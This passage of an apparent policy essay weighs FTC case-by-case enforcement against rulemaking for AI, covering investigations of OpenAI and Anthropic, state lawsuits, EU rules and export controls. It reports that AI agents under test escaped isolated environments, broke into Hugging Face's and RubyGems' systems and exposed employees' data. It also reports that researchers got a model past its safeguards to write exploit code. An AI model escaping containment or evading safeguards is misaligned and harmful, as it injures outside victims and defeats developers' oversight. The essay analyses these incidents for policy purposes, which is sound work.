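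In 2026 the agency still used the "means and instrumentalities" theory against Cox's two partners, which had supplied Cox with misleading sales materials. Those materials were deceptive no matter who used them, whereas a writing assistant can produce honest text as well as fake reviews. That distinction gives developers of general-purpose models some reassurance for now.

### The proposed statement on steering AI outputs

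On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. The FTC reasons that companies have marketed AI as a tool that gives the best answer it can, so consumers reasonably expect it to aim at the truth. A company that steers outputs toward some other goal without telling users may therefore deceive them. A company risks a violation if it misstates how often its system is wrong, or if the errors come from a design choice that users would not expect, but a wrong answer alone is not a violation. Clear and prominent disclosure can prevent the deception, but a line in the terms of service is not enough.

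The proposal also targets state law. A December 2025 executive order had instructed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The order cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, on the grounds that the law might force models to give false results.

This looks like a weak way to displace state law. A court would decide for itself whether a state law conflicts with Section 5. The FTC's own account of disclosure makes a conflict harder to find. If a developer adjusts its model to comply with a state law and says so clearly, users are not misled, and the developer can obey both laws.

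A different problem with the deception theory is that a developer could not easily tell which training choices it has to disclose. Developers train models toward many goals besides accuracy, such as refusing dangerous requests or keeping answers suitable for teenagers. How much of this users already expect is a question of fact, and the FTC infers the answer largely from marketing. DiResta still described the statement as a proposal in mid-August 2026.

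### The investigation of frontier developers

In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing escaped its isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Over the summer, the FTC began investigating frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A senior official told Reuters that Ferguson was already concerned about these developers before the incident made the matter more urgent.

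In public remarks in September, Ferguson favored liability over new regulation. He suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for harm if the tests end in real hacks. He also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask Washington for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. President Trump has likewise said the government can use existing laws against AI companies that cause harm.

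On September 29, technology executives met Trump at the White House and signed an accord on voluntary standards. The next day, an FTC official confirmed the agency's investigation of AI developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The official described the investigation as industry-wide and said the agency would seek information and testimony from developers and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

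The FTC sent the first civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC can use them to compare what a company told the public with what it knew.

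On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic, which was presenting its stock market listing to investors the same day, warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. An investigation can therefore affect a company well before anyone has decided whether it did something wrong. By early December the FTC had announced no complaint against either company.

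Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to deal with AI. In early October it announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix safety incidents immediately. The FTC's investigation is thus one of several ways the administration is pressuring the same companies, and Anthropic has told investors to expect it to face more scrutiny than its competitors.

### The states' lawsuits

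Also on October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they coordinated and share the same lawyers, but each filed in their own state's courts. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The nine attorneys general are all Republicans except Arizona's, who is a Democrat.

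The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while knowing of serious risks, especially to children. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions. They also say OpenAI broke a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states raise the agents' escapes too, and Iowa has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Arizona alleges deception, claiming that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacks from consumers.

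In its suit against OpenAI, Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, and twice that where the victim was elderly or disabled. It has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also wants a ban on self-improving models until the company can show that they will act in line with human values. The suit is based on two state statutes, one on deceptive trade practices and one on children's privacy. If the court granted these requests, a single county judge would be setting conditions for frontier AI research that no legislature has adopted, and there is no accepted test for whether a model will act in line with human values.

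California followed on November 16 with a suit focused on the agents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, according to the complaint described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. California seeks an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it had since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

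### What the FTC would have to prove

A broken safety promise can be deceptive in the same way as a broken privacy policy, the basis of the OkCupid case. Showing that the promise mattered to consumers may be the easier part, because the FTC presumes in its 1983 policy statement on deception that express claims and claims about safety matter to them.

The FTC would have more trouble finding a claim specific enough to be false. "We take misalignment seriously", as OpenAI's spokesperson said after California sued, is too vague to test. A statement that the company runs dangerous tests only in sealed environments is a factual claim, and the Hugging Face incident would be evidence against it. The pledge of computing power falls between the two. A company can make a promise honestly and later fail to keep it, so the FTC would probably have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep the pledge, or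 that it let the public keep relying on the pledge after dropping it. It is also doubtful that many people chose ChatGPT because of OpenAI's research budget.

The White House accord raises the same issues. The FTC cannot enforce its voluntary standards directly, because no statute makes them binding. But if a company falsely tells customers that it follows them, the FTC can sue it for deception. The weakness of this approach is that it gives developers a reason to disclose less. A developer that promises little and describes its testing in general terms faces less legal risk than one that publishes detailed commitments and misses some of them.

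An unfairness claim does not depend on a promise, but it requires substantial injury to consumers, and Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, not a customer of OpenAI. That would not necessarily defeat a claim. The FTC often treats small businesses as consumers, as it did with Cox's customers, and the injured people need not have dealt with the defendant. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held a company liable because fraudsters had used its software to write checks on strangers' bank accounts. OpenAI's link to the harm is closer than Neovi's because the agents were its own, so the FTC could also bring such a case without reviving the theory it rejected in Rytr.

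The people most likely to count as injured consumers are those whose data the agents exposed. According to California's complaint, agents that entered other organizations' systems sometimes reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees could not have avoided this exposure. The FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial, and a court might hesitate to find that it was if the agents saw the records but nobody misused them.

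The agency would also have to weigh the benefits of testing whether a model can hack. Developers run these tests to learn of the danger before release, so a ban could leave the public worse off. The FTC would do better to challenge poor containment, as it challenged Rite Aid's lack of testing and Wyndham's weak security. It could argue that stronger isolation and closer monitoring would have been a small burden compared with the harm. OpenAI's failure to notice a long attack by its own agents would support that argument. OpenAI could respond that it lacked fair notice because no agency had told developers how to contain agents during tests, though this defense would be weaker for the eightieth escape than for the first.

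California did not have to resolve whether the victims were consumers, because it based its claim about endangering the public on public nuisance law. It used its consumer law to challenge allegedly misleading statements about testing. The FTC cannot sue over a public nuisance, so deception is its safer theory against a frontier developer. The incidents would serve mainly as evidence that what the company told its customers was false.

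## Whether enforcement suits a fast-moving technology

The FTC's record supports the usual argument for governing AI through cases less than one might expect. The argument is that rules take too long to write. The FTC can sue once it has evidence, but it can adopt a general rule under Section 5 only through the long Magnuson-Moss procedure.

### Are cases faster?

The table compares how long three FTC rules and two of its cases took. Time is measured from the advance notice for the rules, from when Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition for the first case, and from when a newspaper revealed that OkCupid had shared its users' photos for the second.

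| Action | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on fake reviews | October 2022 | August 2024 | 1 year 10 months |
| Rule on impersonating businesses and government | December 2021 | February 2024 | 2 years 2 months |
| Rule on canceling subscriptions | October 2019 | October 2024 (struck down July 2025) | 5 years |
| Rite Aid case | July 2020 | December 2023 | 3 years 5 months |
| OkCupid case | July 2019 | March 2026 | 6 years 8 months |

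The impersonation rule took 17 months and the fake reviews rule less than 14, counting only from the proposed text. The cases look even slower when measured from the conduct, since Rite Aid began scanning faces in 2012 and OkCupid handed over the photos in 2014.

The two quick rules had an advantage because hardly anyone defends fake reviews or impersonating the tax office. The subscription rule would have required companies to make canceling as easy as signing up, and several industry groups sued. In *Custom Communications v. FTC* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit threw the rule out days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The FTC had skipped the preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which it must publish if a rule's annual effect on the economy reaches $100 million. The agency had estimated a smaller effect, but the judge at its own hearing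 had disagreed.

Meanwhile, the FTC had sued Amazon in June 2023 over how hard it was to cancel a Prime membership. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025. The case took 27 months and outlasted the rule, but the FTC relied heavily on a 2010 statute in which Congress had already required online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges.

Cases are clearly quicker than rules against plain fraud, where a court can halt a business within days of the complaint. The frontier investigation also began quickly. The FTC first demanded documents about three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But OpenAI's agents had already probed Hugging Face in May, according to a Reuters report cited by Constantin (2026) in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, and a demand for documents is an early step. If the FTC took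 as long to reach an order after July as it did after Rite Aid turned off its system, the order would arrive at the end of 2029, when few people would still be using the models it concerned. Cases can also produce information sooner than rules can, but they are not reliably faster at setting a new standard.

### Broad standards and detailed rules

A better argument for Section 5 is that it doesn't need redrafting when technology changes. Its 1938 ban on deception covers advertising for a chatbot as easily as advertising for a patent medicine. Rules can also be broad. The impersonation rule covers both cloned voices and forged letters because it bans impersonation without specifying a technique. Rules that depend more on technical detail are more likely to become outdated or be delayed.

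The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before they adopted it in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The first duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

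Critics of detailed rules can fairly cite this delay, but the EU chose it over enforcing the duties before companies knew what would satisfy them, which is roughly what Coinbase accused the SEC of doing. Companies now have fixed dates to plan for.

The EU did not postpone its rules for the most capable models. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The Commission has formally asked developers how they protect their models from security threats and whether they allow independent testing. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software library service. The missing report is itself a problem for OpenAI under the AI Act, whereas the FTC would have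 to find a misleading statement or an injured consumer before it could act.

The EU's Act is detailed, but its scope is disputed and it still has a gap where the recent incidents happened. The Commission maintains that advanced developers' duties run from the start of training until a model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, added that a developer can respond to a recall by saying it has switched to a different model.

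### Guesswork, targets and reversals

Companies that have to infer their duties from settlements tend to get cautious legal advice. Morgan Lewis's *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026) suggests that companies consider setting up AI governance committees, auditing important decisions for bias and documenting where their training data came from. These steps are sensible, but no general federal rule requires them, and a small firm cannot easily tell which ones it could skip.

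A more serious concern is that an agency that picks its cases one at a time has trouble proving that it picked them fairly. Curi wrote that the FTC's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning of disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence is thin, since other AI companies received demands too. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had tried to designate a "supply chain risk".

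The FTC also has less internal opposition than it used to. Congress designed it to have five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case shows what a minority can contribute. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and when the FTC approved its budget request in April 2026, it reported the vote as 2–0.

Supporters of enforcement can reply that rules do not last either. The Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025. In April 2024, the FTC banned most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival. A Texas judge blocked that rule before it took effect, and the agency's new leadership dropped the appeal.

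These examples show that a rule offers less stability than its advocates suggest. But an agency that repeals a rule normally has to propose the change, answer comments and defend its reasons in court. The FTC could drop the standard in the Rytr order without taking any of these steps, and competitors who had changed their products because of it had no say.

### The export controls on Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed how fast the government can move against one company when it skips most of these steps. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. On June 12 the department ordered the company to cut off every foreign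 national, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic trained a new filter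 that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

Other developers took note. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad release in July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He explains why in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. No single step created a license, he argues, but a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will not treat the next request as optional. The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it.

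Critics on the right reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an "involuntary" system of preapproval. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

The export controls resembled regulation by enforcement in that other companies had to infer a standard from what happened to Anthropic. They had much less information than Rite Aid's competitors did. The Commerce Department published no complaint, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from notice and comment and from most ordinary court review. Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. The company has an obvious interest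 in that argument, but the government never published a threshold for when a bypass justifies a recall.

Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government acted within three days of the release, faster than it could have written a rule or brought an FTC case. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, that speed would have mattered a great deal.

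### Harm that has not happened yet

An FTC case usually follows an injury, but the law does not require one. Section 5 also covers practices "likely to cause" substantial injury, and a court can stop a violation that is about to happen. The risk to each person can also be small. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC found that a tractor maker had acted unfairly by not properly warning farmers that hot fuel could spray from the tank. Such accidents were very rare among more than a million tractors, but they had caused severe burns and a death.

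In that case the agency could count the accidents. No such record exists for a model that might help someone release a pathogen, and estimates of how likely that is vary enormously. A judge deciding whether an injury is "likely" may reasonably conclude that it is not, even though the possible harm is great enough to justify precautions. The FTC would also have to show that the harm outweighs the benefits of a product that millions of people use.

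Deterrence answers part of this objection. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison between liability after harm and safety rules that apply beforehand. Liability works well where companies know more about their risks than the government does, which is true of AI developers. It works badly where the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or where victims cannot trace the harm to its source. Liability gives a developer no more financial reason to avoid a possible loss of $1 trillion than to avoid one just large enough to bankrupt it. FTC enforcement is a weaker deterrent than an ordinary lawsuit for damages, because a first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine.

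Enforcement orders also come too late to undo some harms. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and an order for the developer to delete them does not apply to copies that others hold.

The FTC's investigative powers are more useful here. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about companion chatbots. It could ask frontier developers, before anyone is harmed, how they isolate agents during tests. But it has to know what to ask, and the answers describe a company at one moment. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has argued that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting, backed by the power to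 investigate, before the next major incident. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, so a reporting duty would work only if developers monitor their own systems.

### Staff and money

The FTC is small for what it is supposed to do. For fiscal 2026 Congress approved $383.6 million and 1,100 full-time positions, according to National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). Section 5 covers most of the roughly six million American firms with employees. The exceptions are banks, airlines and a few other kinds of business. That leaves more than 5,000 firms for each position, and many staff work on mergers and monopolies.

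The FTC has asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 positions for fiscal 2027. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needs the money to pay for expensive lawsuits and hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. National Law Review's *FTC's Proposed Budget Trims Staff* (2025) reported that the agency had proposed cutting its consumer protection bureau by over $18 million and 32 positions the year before.

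The ratio matters most for ordinary AI products. Thousands of companies sell chatbots, detectors and automated hiring tools, and the FTC can sue a handful a year. Most sellers of exaggerated AI claims will probably never hear from it. State attorneys general and other federal agencies add capacity. The SEC, for example, pursues companies that exaggerate their AI to investors.

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so the difficulty in overseeing frontier developers is technical expertise, not the number of firms. The FTC needs staff who can judge whether a test environment was secure, which paralegals cannot do. A rule would not remove that need, because an agency needs similar expertise to write a good rule and more staff to enforce it.

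### Mixed designs

Most current proposals combine general duties with enforcement against individual firms. They differ in who writes the duties and how much detail those contain.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, protect personal data and promote competition. They argue that the government has accumulated "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other industries. An agency could hire the specialists the FTC lacks, but it would take time to build and would still be subject to political pressure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and in 2025 the administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

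Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces securities statutes under the SEC's supervision. A similar body for AI would have no statute to enforce and no agency supervising it unless Congress provided them.

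State laws in California and New York already require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. An Illinois law will soon require them to hire independent auditors. A state that sues under such a law need only show that the developer failed to file the report or hire the auditor.

In Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The article also suggests that officials could keep their test questions classified and still publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review a model. Conner would add a temporary power to restrict models, provided the government discloses its use and courts can review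 it. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. These proposals would keep most of the June order's speed and give the company a way to contest it.

A safe harbor protects a company from some kinds of liability if it meets a stated standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from certain lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools if they publish technical details about their models. The FTC already runs a safe harbor for children's privacy, in which it approves industry guidelines and treats companies that follow them as complying with its rule. Safe harbors would remove much of the guesswork about what the law requires. But a weak or outdated standard can protect careless companies, so someone has to keep revising it.

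The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, recommended in 2017 that agencies consider inviting public comment on policy statements. The FTC issued its July 2026 statement on steering AI outputs as a proposal, so developers could object before it was final. Inviting comment on such statements is the easiest of the designs to adopt, because it needs no new statute and avoids the Magnuson-Moss procedure. An FTC statement on how to contain AI agents during tests could give developers fair notice within months. But it would not bind them, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that ignoring it was unfair or deceptive.
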